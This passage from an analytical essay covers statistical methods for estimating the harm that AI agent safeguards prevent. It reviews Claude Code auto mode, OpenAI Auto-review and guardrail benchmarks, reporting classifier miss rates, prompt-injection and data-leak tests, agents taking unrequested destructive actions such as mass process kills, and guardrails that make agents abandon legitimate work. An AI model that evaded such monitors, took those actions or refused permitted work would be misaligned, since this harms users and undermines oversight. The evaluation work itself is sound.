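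De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, add a check for whether apparent agreement comes from several experts. Most records contain only one expert's decision per case, so apparent agreement may come from one person who handles all the cases of a certain type. They calculate how much a predicted decision would change if each expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They don't treat a case as an example of agreement if one or a few experts dominate the prediction.

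The safeguard would fail this check because a single classifier made all 1,000 decisions in band C. An operator could better test for agreement by asking several database administrators to judge the blocked commands separately, without seeing the safeguard's decisions. Agreement among classifiers trained on similar data would be weaker evidence, since they may have learned the same mistakes.

Even agreement among many experts can be wrong. The 2021 paper explores this with emergency department records and simulated decisions by 20 experts about which patients need priority care. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A model trained only on whether patients were hospitalized scored about 0.80. Adding the experts' consistent decisions raised this to about 0.86, even when the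 experts often made mistakes about other patients. The simulations then gave the experts a bias against women:

| Simulated bias | AUC without expert decisions | AUC with consistent expert decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
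| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method still worked when only some experts were biased or when their bias had exceptions. When every expert turned away every woman, the model learned the bias as if it were expertise. Records of decisions alone aren't enough to distinguish this case from one in which the experts agree because they are right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether adding the experts' decisions changes how often the model selects members of each group. The gap between women and men shifted by 0.588 in the last simulation, compared with 0.104 to 0.210 in the others. They treat a large shift as a warning rather than proof, because a correct change can also affect groups differently. An operator could similarly look for a superficial feature that the blocked commands share. For example, if both administrators and the safeguard reject every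 command with a "force" option, the word itself may be triggering the rejections, even when the command only clears a scratch folder.

If the assumption is right, it provides a useful minimum. If every band C action would have done at least $100 of damage, the threshold for a justified block, then m is at least $100, the total without a safeguard is at least $199,000, and the harm prevented is at least $145,000. If only one block in ten is justified, the minimum for m falls to $10 and the minimum for the harm prevented falls to $55,000. Neither case gives a maximum, because the label "harmful" applies equally to a $100 mistake and to the loss of a company's customer records.

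## Leaving the blocked actions out of the estimate

Every extrapolation into band C depends on an assumption about how harm grows above the safeguard's cutoff. An operator who doesn't want to make such an assumption can ask a narrower question that can be answered from the log. Trimming, overlap weighting and restricting the policies being compared all narrow the question by excluding the always-blocked actions. The resulting estimates can be sound, but they don't measure the total harm that the safeguard prevents.

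### Trimming

Trimming drops every action whose propensity is zero, or below a small cutoff that the analyst chooses. With e(x) as the propensity and h(x) as the mean harm of actions with record x if they run, the harm prevented among the remaining actions is

sum over actions with e(x) > 0 of [1 − e(x)] × h(x)

In the running example, trimming removes band C and leaves the $45,000 prevented in band B. IPW gives the same figure, but an analyst who trims states that it covers only the 99,000 actions that had some chance of running.

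The trimmed figure is enough to judge whether the coin in band B pays for itself. If each block there costs $4 in lost work, the 4,500 blocks cost $18,000, which is less than the $45,000 of harm they prevent. Whether a safeguard that costs $200,000 overall is worth having depends on band C, which the trimmed figure leaves out.

A cutoff above zero also makes the estimate steadier. In the earlier variant where each band C call had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, a single $2,000 leak added $20 million to the IPW estimate of harm without a safeguard. Trimming at a propensity of 0.01 drops band C, so the estimate stays near $99,000 whether or not a call leaks. But the cutoff determines which actions are included, so changing it changes the quantity being estimated.

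Koo and colleagues note that trimming limits the conclusions to a better-supported population. A related remedy changes the intervention so that it only calls for treatments found in the data. They object that this "moves the goalposts", a phrase they credit to Crump and co-authors, and prefer to keep the original question and bound the answer with a smoothness limit. Their objection is weaker when someone needs an answer to the narrower question. Few operators plan to let the most dangerous commands run, but many want to know whether to be stricter or looser with the doubtful ones.

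### Overlap weights

Arbour and colleagues group trimming with a 2018 method by Li and co-authors, since both shift the question toward cases with more overlap. The method, overlap weighting, needs no cutoff. It gives each executed action a weight of 1 − e(x) and each blocked action a weight of e(x), then compares the average harm in the two weighted groups. An action runs with probability e(x) and then counts 1 − e(x), so the quantity estimated is

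sum of e(x) × [1 − e(x)] × h(x), divided by the sum of e(x) × [1 − e(x)]

The product e(x) × [1 − e(x)] is largest when the propensity e(x) is one half and falls to zero when e(x) is zero or one. Bands A and C therefore drop out automatically, and the result is $10, the average harm prevented by a block in band B. No weight is larger than one, so one leaked call can't dominate the estimate as it can with IPW.

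An operator could use the $10 to decide whether to replace the coin with a rule that always blocks band B. The stricter rule is worthwhile if each block costs less than $10 in lost work.

This works neatly because every action in band B has the same propensity. Suppose instead that the safeguard ran actions in the lower half of the band, where the mean harm is $4, half of the time, and actions in the upper half, where it is $16, only 2% of the time. The mean across the band is still $10, but the overlap-weighted average is $4.87, because each action in the upper half counts about a thirteenth as much as one in the lower half. Applying $4.87 to the whole band would underestimate the benefit of blocking it by about half. Overlap weights give the least influence to the actions that the safeguard treats most consistently, which at the top of the scale are the ones it rates most dangerous.

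### Restricting the actions or the policies

Sachdeva and colleagues study two restrictions for choosing a policy from a log with missing actions. Action restriction changes every candidate policy so that it never takes an action the logging policy never took. If a candidate takes action y in situation x with probability π(y | x), its restricted version takes each supported action with probability

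π(y | x) / [1 − the probability that π gives to unsupported actions in x]

and never takes an unsupported one. A safeguard has two options for each proposal, run or block, and for band C only blocking has support. A candidate that would run half of band C therefore becomes one that blocks all of it. Having no safeguard puts all the probability on running, so the formula divides zero by zero, and the operator has to add a rule that such actions stay blocked. "No safeguard" then becomes "block only band C", with an expected harm of $99,000. Set against the current $54,000, this shows that dropping the coin and running all of band B would add $45,000 of harm.

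Sachdeva and colleagues point out that if the best action in some situation lacks support, no restricted policy can choose it, even when the log contains many similar actions in similar situations. For a safeguard, a harmless command with a high risk score therefore stays blocked. If each new safeguard learns only from its predecessor's log, it also keeps every earlier outright block and may add more.

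Policy restriction leaves the candidate policies unchanged but discards any whose share of unsupported actions exceeds a limit κ, which the analyst sets. With no safeguard, that share is 1%, so a κ of 0.5% rules out having no safeguard but allows a safeguard that lets up to 500 of the 1,000 band C actions run.

In Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments on image labels and credit card records, action restriction did poorly on both data sets. Although it had no bias from missing support, they suspect it often removed the best actions from consideration. It also gained the least from additional training data. Policy restriction and the doubly robust estimator did well on both. Unlike the doubly robust estimator, policy restriction doesn't use an outcome model, so a poor one can't affect it.

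Policy restriction requires choosing a value for its tuning parameter. On the image data, a value chosen from the log alone performed within about 1.2 percentage points of the best available value, even when the logging policy never took 81% of the actions. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend policy restriction for practical use, especially when the outcome model may be wrong.

That recommendation needs care when the outcome is harm. In the experiments, rewards lay within a range of one, so a κ of 0.5% limited the error to 0.005 per decision. If one agent action can do $100,000 of damage, the same κ allows an error of up to $50 million in the running example, because κ limits how many unsupported actions a policy runs, not how much damage they do. The advantage over action restriction also came from allowing some unsupported actions. This is riskier for agents, since an untested command may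 destroy a database, while an untested label on a picture loses at most one point.

An operator worried about rare disasters should probably set κ to zero. That leaves the three policies that always block band C, with expected harms of $9,000, $54,000 and $99,000. Once the operator has put a dollar value on the lost work, the log is enough to choose among them.

Koo and colleagues list a further option, which adjusts the existing probabilities instead of replacing them. For example, the operator could estimate the expected harm if the odds of running each action tripled. In band B, the chance of running would rise from 50% to 75%, and the expected harm would rise from $54,000 to $76,500. In band C, the chance would stay at zero, so the estimate doesn't require the unseen outcomes of running those actions. This option suits an operator who is considering slightly relaxing a rule where it already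 blocks some actions and allows others.

### A stricter safeguard with a lower score

Each of these estimates covers a set of actions that depends on the safeguard, so they are unreliable for comparing safeguards. Suppose a company tests two safeguards on the same 100,000 proposals and trims each log separately. One is the safeguard from the running example. The other is stricter and always blocks band B as well as band C.

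| | Laxer safeguard | Stricter safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Actions left after trimming | 99,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated harm prevented | $45,000 | $0 |
| True harm prevented if band C averages $20 | $65,000 | $110,000 |
| True harm prevented if band C averages $2,000 | $2,045,000 | $2,090,000 |
| Harm that still occurs | $54,000 | $9,000 |

Only band A remains in the stricter safeguard's trimmed log, so its estimate is zero, as it was with IPW. A company that bought the safeguard with the higher estimate would get the one that lets through six times as much harm. Comparing percentages would lead to the same choice, since the laxer safeguard prevents 45% of the harm in its trimmed log and the stricter one prevents 0%.

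After trimming, the estimate includes only the harm a safeguard prevents by blocking actions that it sometimes lets run. If the laxer safeguard let band B actions run 1% of the time instead of half the time, the estimate of the harm it prevents would average $89,100. If it never let them run, it would prevent another $900 of harm, but the estimate would fall to zero.

The company can avoid this by fixing the set of actions in advance and evaluating both safeguards on the laxer one's log. That log covers bands A and B, where the laxer safeguard prevents $45,000 of harm and the stricter one would prevent $90,000. Both safeguards always block band C, so they prevent the same unknown amount of harm there, and the stricter one would prevent $45,000 more overall.

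The same reasoning applies to comparing safeguards from different vendors. Each safeguard can rate the same logged proposals without running them, and the comparison needs outcomes only for the actions on which their verdicts differ. If another vendor's safeguard would run 100 of the band C actions, the difference again depends on harm that nobody has observed.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

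Published evaluations of real safeguards have a similar gap. One of the best-documented safeguards is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve most commands. In auto mode, a classifier makes that decision instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the design. File reads and edits inside the project folder run without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or tool outputs, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first pass answers yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it flags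 the action, a second pass reasons more carefully before giving a verdict. The default policy at the time had more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and sending internal data outside the company.

Some blocks are easier to override than others. Under an ordinary rule, an exception or a clear request from the user can allow the action. A blocked command may therefore run later, but because the user chose to approve it, its outcome may not represent those of the other blocked commands.

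In August, Anthropic described a category of hard denies, including sending code or secrets to an outside destination, which the classifier is designed never to approve. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. The classifier still has to recognize these actions, so it may miss some. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate deny list that takes effect before the classifier and that nobody can override. Anthropic says these rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts, so an action that matches the list has a propensity of exactly zero.

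### What the published figures measure

The March article reports three tests of the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) adds comparisons with human approval.

| Result for auto mode | What Anthropic tested | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% false alarms | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Interruptions to harmless work |
| 17% misses | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Failure to stop actions that people judged dangerous |
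| 5.7% misses | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Failure to stop a staged kind of attack |
| 89% caught, against 13.6% by human testers | 1,053 dangerous commands shown as text | Recognition of obvious danger |
| 2.4% of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm, against 6.3% under manual approval | Real sessions from May and June 2026 | Harm that still occurs |

The false-alarm rate helps a team judge how much of a nuisance auto mode would be. If all 10,000 calls were harmless, auto mode would have blocked about 40, compared with 850 if the first pass had decided alone. Anthropic says that a false alarm typically leads to one retry. The rate can't measure harm prevented, because it covers only blocks of harmless actions.

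The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. The refused actions never ran, so they have no outcome. The others may have run, but Anthropic doesn't report what harm they did, so "dangerous" here is a judgment. The sample is also small, with about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. It also excludes any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The reason for the misses may be more useful than the rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

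In the synthetic test, the classifier missed about 57 of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. This shows how well it recognizes that kind of attack, but the test involved no real loss to prevent. Miss rates also depend heavily on which actions the testers choose. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had permitted, and they attributed the difference to the workload.

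Even a precise miss rate wouldn't measure the share of harm prevented, because it counts every action equally. Suppose a safeguard stops 89 of 100 dangerous commands. If each blocked command would have done $100 of damage and each of the other 11 did $100,000, the safeguard prevented less than 1% of the harm. If the two amounts were swapped, it prevented more than 99%.

### Comparing auto mode with human approval

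For the August comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937. Testers and auto mode both caught 137 of the commands, and neither caught 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

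Approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command, so the study couldn't measure harm. It can still help someone choose between auto mode and the human testers as reviewers, since both judged the same commands. Auto mode beat the testers by enough that it would probably also beat a typical user at spotting blatant danger, although testers with none of their own data at stake may pay less attention than developers do. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which suggests that many of them aren't reading closely either.

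The figures for flagged sessions come closest to measuring observed harm. Anthropic took sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale of 0 to 10, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. A harmful action rated 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

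This comparison could in principle provide evidence about blocked actions, because people let many commands run that auto mode would block. If Anthropic had assigned the two modes at random and recorded losses in all sessions, the difference would estimate how much more harm auto mode prevents than manual approval does. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the monitoring flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, 10,000 sessions of each kind would include about 6.3 with serious harm under manual approval and 7.2 under auto mode, which would reverse the ranking.

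Sessions with the same severity grade can also involve very different losses. Of two sessions graded 7, one might lose a table that a backup restores in a minute, and the other a table that can't be recovered. Both groups of sessions had some form of approval, so even a perfect comparison between them would leave out the harm that both forms prevent.

Anthropic also describes individual blocks at the company. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The block was very likely right. But training jobs often save their progress at intervals, so the loss might have been a few minutes of computing or several days, and Anthropic's description doesn't include an estimate.

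### A company testing its own product

Anthropic designed auto mode, chose most of the tests and published the August results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It had a commercial reason to pick comparisons that favored auto mode, and it reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. But it also published the 17% miss rate and still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

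Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the content it read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without additional safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent in that test.

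OpenAI has published similar figures for Auto-review, in which a second agent judges actions that its coding agent Codex wants to take outside a restricted environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the environment and 720 went to review, which rejected seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The effects that the seven rejected actions would have had are unknown.

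Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous cases, so they measured safety largely on synthetic ones. Auto-review stopped 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's request and 99.3% of a set of prompt-injection attacks. The 90.3% can't be compared directly with the 83% implied by Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because OpenAI tested synthetic actions and Anthropic tested real ones. Such figures are most useful within one company, for checking whether new versions of a classifier do better on the same test set.

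A comparison based on actual outcomes has to let some harmful commands run. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, let them run in isolated containers and found harmful outcomes in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode. They used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, and the two arms ran in different agent software, so approval may not account for the whole difference.

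## Running some blocked actions: random release and isolated copies

When the safeguard blocks every action in band C, an operator has to either extrapolate into the band or leave it out. The operator could avoid this choice by letting a few of those actions run, either in the real system or in an isolated copy.

### How Stripe measured the fraud it was blocking

The payments company Stripe scores card payments for fraud and blocks those with high scores, so it can't observe whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Michael Manapat described the problem in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, and explained Stripe's solution at length in a 2018 talk with the same title.

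Manapat describes a model that blocks every payment with a score above 50. A year later, the company trains a second model in the same way on newer data, and it performs much worse. He attributes most of the decline to the first model, which had blocked much of the fraud that the second one needed to learn from, though fraudsters also change their methods.

Stripe's first remedy was to let each payment above the threshold through with a probability of 0.05. Manapat illustrates this with made-up numbers. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50, and 10,000 of those are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. Stripe releases 5,000 of them, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent.

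The rule's precision, the share of its blocks that stop real fraud, is therefore about 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%. Estimating its recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, means counting each released payment 20 times (1 / 0.05 = 20), the same weight IPW would give it.

fraud above the threshold = 4,000 × 20 = 80,000
all fraud = 80,000 + 10,000 = 90,000
recall = 80,000 / 90,000 = 0.89

The estimate of 80,000 frauds is also precise, with a standard error of about 1,200, because it is based on 4,000 observed frauds. Stripe used the same weight of 20 when it trained new models on the released payments.

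Stripe can use the same log to test other thresholds before putting them into use. In a smaller example, Manapat has a released fraudulent payment with a weight of 5 and a released legitimate one with a lower score and a weight of 4. Blocking payments that score above 50 would stop both, for a precision of 5/9, or 56%. Raising the threshold to 62 would stop only the fraudulent one, so precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay the same.

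### Random release in payments and lending today

Some payment companies still randomize part of their traffic. Adyen, for example, adjusts the details of payments to make banks more likely to approve them, and picks some of the adjustments at random. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compared estimates from this traffic with the results of live tests. The correlation was above 0.8 every week for propensity weighting but negative for an outcome model. The variance of the weighted estimates mostly disappeared after about a million transactions. But the worst result of a bad adjustment at Adyen is a declined payment, whereas releasing a suspected fraud can lose the whole amount.

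Companies are more reluctant to release payments they believe are fraudulent. In *Virtual Control Group*, Tocker (2022), of Meta, writes that releasing some as a control group is costly because it lets bad activity in, and that product or regulatory constraints often rule it out. He instead extrapolates, estimating the fraud rate among blocked payments from similar payments that went through. *SR-Fraud* (2026) also uses a substitute for the missing outcomes. In replays of past payments, the substitute and the true outcomes led to the same choice of which kind of payment to release. The substitute raised recall by 12.3 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for the true outcomes. The paper doesn't claim that the substitute can show whether any single blocked payment was fraudulent.

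Insurers learn whether a claim is fraudulent by investigating it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing claims for investigation with probability proportional to predicted risk, instead of always taking the riskiest. Because insurers can investigate only a limited number of claims, a less risky claim sometimes replaces a riskier one, and more fraud can go undetected.

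Lenders have occasionally approved loans at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses 1,967 small loans that the German lender Kreditech granted without scoring the applicants. These loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of loans Kreditech had accepted in the normal way. Such data is rare. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues also used a sample of randomly approved loans, and they name only three earlier papers with similar data. They found that tests using only previously accepted borrowers gave misleading results.

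A lender can lose no more than it lent, and random approval at Kreditech less than doubled the default rate. In the running example, the actions that ran did $0.57 of harm on average. Running every action would raise the average to $1.19 in the first world, about twice as much, but to $20.99 in the second, about 37 times as much.

### A 5% release in band C

Suppose each action in band C has a 1% chance of causing a $200,000 loss and otherwise does nothing. The mean harm m is then $2,000, as in the second world, and the expected harm from running all 1,000 actions is $2 million. If the operator releases each action with probability 0.05, about 50 run, and the expected loss is $100,000.

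| Losses among the released actions | Probability | Estimated harm in band C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | $0 |
| One | 30% | $4 million |
| Two or more | 9% | $8 million or more |

These estimates average $2 million, so the method is unbiased. But each loss counts 20 times, so every possible estimate is a multiple of $4 million and none is close to the truth. The most likely estimate is zero, which IPW also gives when no blocked actions are released.

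The usual error bars don't show the operator how large the losses could still be. Manapat recommends bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the log and checking how much the estimate varies between them. If none of the 50 released actions caused a loss, every new sample also consists of zeros, and the error bar for band C has no width. A direct calculation shows that, with no losses in 50 releases, the chance of a loss per action could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. If each loss is $200,000, m could be anything up to about $11,600.

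The 50 harmless releases do help estimate how often blocks are false alarms. Under the earlier $100 threshold, at most about 5.8% of the blocks in band C were justified, again at 95% confidence. Stripe's precision and recall are also based on counts, in this case of fraudulent payments, so they are much easier to estimate than a total that depends on a few huge losses.

### The cost of observing enough losses

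Let p be the chance that a released action causes a loss and L the size of the loss. To observe k losses on average, the operator has to release k/p actions. Each costs p × L in expectation, so the total cost is

(k / p) × p × L = k × L

When losses are rare, the standard error of the estimated harm is about 1/√k of the true value, where k is the number of losses observed, so ten losses leave an error of about 32%. For a given k, this approximation doesn't depend on the chance of a loss or the release rate.

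| Loss in band C | Mean harm m | Releases for ten losses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of $200 | $20 | 100 | $2,000 |
| 1% chance of $200,000 | $2,000 | 1,000 | $2 million |
| 0.1% chance of $2 million | $2,000 | 10,000 | $20 million |

The operator in the example pays $2 million for a rough estimate of m. If exactly ten of 1,000 releases cause a loss, the 95% confidence interval for m runs from about $1,000 to $3,700. Cutting the error to 10% would take 100 losses, at a cost of $20 million.

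A lower release rate only spreads the harm over more time. At 5%, the operator needs 20 logs the size of the example to reach 1,000 releases. Over that period, the band C actions would do $40 million of harm if they all ran, so releasing 5% of them at random would allow about $2 million of it. A large company might accept that to decide how strict its safeguard should be for years to come.

Manapat suggests treating release as a budget, such as $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month. In band C, that pays for five releases a month, so 1,000 releases would take almost 17 years. A single loss would use up 20 months of the budget.

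Random release is tolerable when each loss has a known limit, losses are frequent enough to observe, and the operator can repay whoever suffers them. Payments meet these conditions fairly well. The payment amount limits the direct loss, most of the released payments in Manapat's example were fraudulent, and Stripe could refund the business. Small unauthorized orders that agents are blocked from placing might also meet the conditions.

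Deleting production data or publishing customer records usually fails at least one of these conditions. If losses are heavy-tailed, random release may also miss the rare loss that accounts for most of the harm. Money can't undo the exposure of someone's medical file, and an operator who deliberately released such an action after the safeguard flagged it would have trouble justifying that to the person harmed.

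### Releasing a whole task

An agent may try again after a block, as Manapat's fraudsters do when they enter the same card ten times in a row. If the safeguard draws a new random number for every attempt, a command with a 5% release probability has a 40% chance of running at least once in ten attempts. The weight of 20 is still correct for each attempt, but the attempts aren't independent, so the error bars are wrong. The operator also releases dangerous commands far more often than planned.

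Manapat solves this by making one random decision for the whole checkout session, which releases either every attempt in it or none. For an agent, this would mean one decision per task. This also captures harm that takes several steps. If leaking a secret takes one blocked command to read it and another to send it, releasing each command independently with a probability of 0.05 lets both run in only one in 400 tasks, so most releases would look harmless. But releasing a whole task exposes the system to everything the agent tries during it, so each release is riskier.

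### Release probabilities that fall with the score

Stripe later replaced the flat 5% with probabilities that fall as the score rises. In Manapat's examples, a payment scoring 55 has a 30% chance of release, one scoring 65 has a 20% chance, and one scoring 100 has perhaps one chance in 1,000 or 10,000. He argues that a payment scoring 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so Stripe learns little by releasing it and more by releasing payments near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain.

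This makes sense for setting the threshold, but it is a poor way to estimate total harm. An action with loss chance p, loss size L and release probability r adds about p × L² / r to the variance of the estimate and r × p × L to the expected loss. For a given total expected loss, the variance is lowest when r is proportional to √L. If the highest-scoring actions risk losses 100 times as large as the others, the operator should release them ten times as often. Few operators would do that, because those are the losses they most need to avoid.

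Very small release probabilities also make the estimate unstable. Stripe tracked precision and recall over the previous 90 days, and at first the figures jumped sharply. Manapat traced the jumps to single payments that Stripe had released with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each of these payments counted 10,000 times, so the figures jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day window.

If the release probability falls to zero, the blocked tail shrinks but doesn't disappear. Suppose the operator releases 5% of the 900 lower-scoring actions in band C and always blocks the top 100. If those 100 would do $1.8 million of the band's $2 million in harm, the operator can use the releases to measure only the other $200,000. The blocked tail shrinks by 90%, from 1,000 actions to 100, but its share of the total harm without a safeguard falls only from 95% to 86%.

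A safeguard that uses a fixed cutoff and never releases a blocked action still produces some accidental variation, because nearly identical actions can score just above and just below the cutoff. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) shows that this variation is informative only about actions near the cutoff, unless the effect is the same everywhere.

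### Running blocked actions in an isolated copy

An operator can avoid most of the harm by running blocked commands in an isolated copy, such as a virtual machine with a recent snapshot of the real system and no connection to the outside. The operator can run all 1,000 band C commands this way, so every propensity inside the copy is one. Positivity then holds, and no action needs a weight above one.

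Suppose ten of the 1,000 commands delete a customer database and the other 990 delete nothing of value. Releasing a random 5% of the commands would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Running every command in an isolated copy finds all ten and uses some computing time.

However, the copy records only what happens inside it. It shows that a database is gone, but most of the $200,000 loss comes from what follows, such as customers who can't place orders and staff who spend days restoring data. If a command run in the copy sends a password to a stranger, the message never arrives, so the copy can't record any harm that would have resulted. In the PocketOS incident, a copy would have shown the storage volume disappearing, but not the 30 hours of disruption or the recovery from Railway's off-site backups.

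The operator therefore has to estimate what each recorded change would cost. The operator is in the second world if each deletion costs $200,000, and in the first if backups work and each costs $2,000. With the copy, the operator has to estimate the cost of ten known deletions rather than the effects of 1,000 unknown commands, and someone who knows the business has a much better chance of doing that.

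The copy also has to match the real system in the ways that affect an action's outcome. A deletion that succeeds in the copy might fail in production because the agent lacks permission there. If the copy contains only test data, running the command shows only its effect on test data, which the operator may already know from the log.

### Tasks with and without a guardrail

Running blocked commands one at a time doesn't show what the agent would have done next. Several 2026 studies instead run the same tasks with and without a guardrail, in environments where damage doesn't matter. The runs with the guardrail include whatever the agent does after a block, so the guardrail's results include any harm from retries.

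*OSGuard* ran 45 desktop tasks both ways. In each, the user's request was harmless, but the researchers had set up the computer so that an easy shortcut would cause damage. One task asked the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also held other history worth keeping. After each run, a program checked the computer's state, such as whether certain files were unchanged.

Without the guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the other two runs ended after repeated blocks. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe one, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. The paired runs show a small benefit, two fewer unsafe runs in 45, which could easily be due to chance. IPW would have shown no benefit. The same guardrail had classified 79.9% of separate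 actions correctly, so a good score on single actions doesn't guarantee much protection over a whole task.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, found a much larger effect. They gave Claude Code 100 programming tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad behavior, and ran every task three times with their guardrail and three times without it. Each of the 600 runs started in a fresh container. The agent behaved abnormally in 69.0% of runs without the guardrail and 26.7% of runs with it, a reduction of 42.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.0 to 51.7). But it refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of the runs with the guardrail and in none of the runs without it.

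The guardrail in this study is a set of instructions to the agent and doesn't intercept anything, so the result may not apply to a safeguard that blocks actions. The three reviewers could also tell which runs had the guardrail, which may have influenced their ratings. "Abnormal" includes faults that may do no damage, such as an unsupported claim in the final report.

*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) tested a guardrail that checks tool calls before they run. The authors work at Responsible AI Labs, which developed the guardrail. They used 400 scenarios with four models, for 1,600 runs in each condition. The rate of unsafe tool calls was 10.6% without the guardrail, 7.7% with it, and 7.1% when the agent could also revise its plan after a block. With plan revision, the rate fell from 21.5% to 10.5% for file and database work, but only from 21.5% to 16.5% for system administration.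 If mistakes in system administration do the most harm, the guardrail prevents a smaller share of the harm than of the unsafe calls.

In *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a language model simulates even the tools, generating the result of each call. This allows tests of actions that would be hard to stage, but the damage is only as realistic as the model's prediction of what a command does. Across ten agent setups, a module that revises the agent's reasoning before it acts raised the average rate of avoiding unsafe actions by 5.4 percentage points on tasks that looked routine but required something forbidden. It also raised the completion rate by 18.2 points on tasks that looked risky but were allowed.

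### From the copy to deployment

To use results from a copy, an operator has to assume that actions with the same record x do the same average harm in both places:

E[Y(run) | x, copy] = E[Y(run) | x, deployment]

Using results from an isolated copy requires assuming that an action would have the same outcome in the real environment, which statisticians call transportability. This assumption resembles exchangeability, except that it compares two environments instead of executed and blocked actions. It is fairly plausible when the outcome is whether a command deletes a file, provided the copy has the same data and permissions, but much less plausible when the outcome is the harm caused by losing the file.

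The operator can partly check the assumption by taking actions from bands A and B that ran in the real system and rerunning them in the copy, starting from the state the system was in at the time. The operator then compares the priced damage with the recorded harm. If they don't match, the copy probably can't be trusted for band C either. Even if they match, the copy may be wrong about band C, where the losses are larger and may involve backups or customers that the smaller incidents never affected.

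Results from benchmark tasks need a further adjustment, because researchers chose the tasks to be dangerous. In OSGuard, the guardrail reduced unsafe runs by 4.4 percentage points on tasks that all contained a damaging shortcut. If only one real task in 100 contains such a shortcut and the guardrail has no effect on the rest, the reduction in deployment is about 0.04 percentage points. An operator who replays the agent's own blocked commands doesn't need this adjustment, because those commands already have the mix found in deployment.

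The operator can also use the copy to decide which actions to release. If 990 of the 1,000 band C commands do nothing harmful in the copy, the operator could let similar commands run in the real system at little risk and see whether they are harmless there too. The other ten would stay blocked, so their real cost would still be unknown. The commands still blocked would be 0.01% of all proposals but could account for nearly all of the $2 million.
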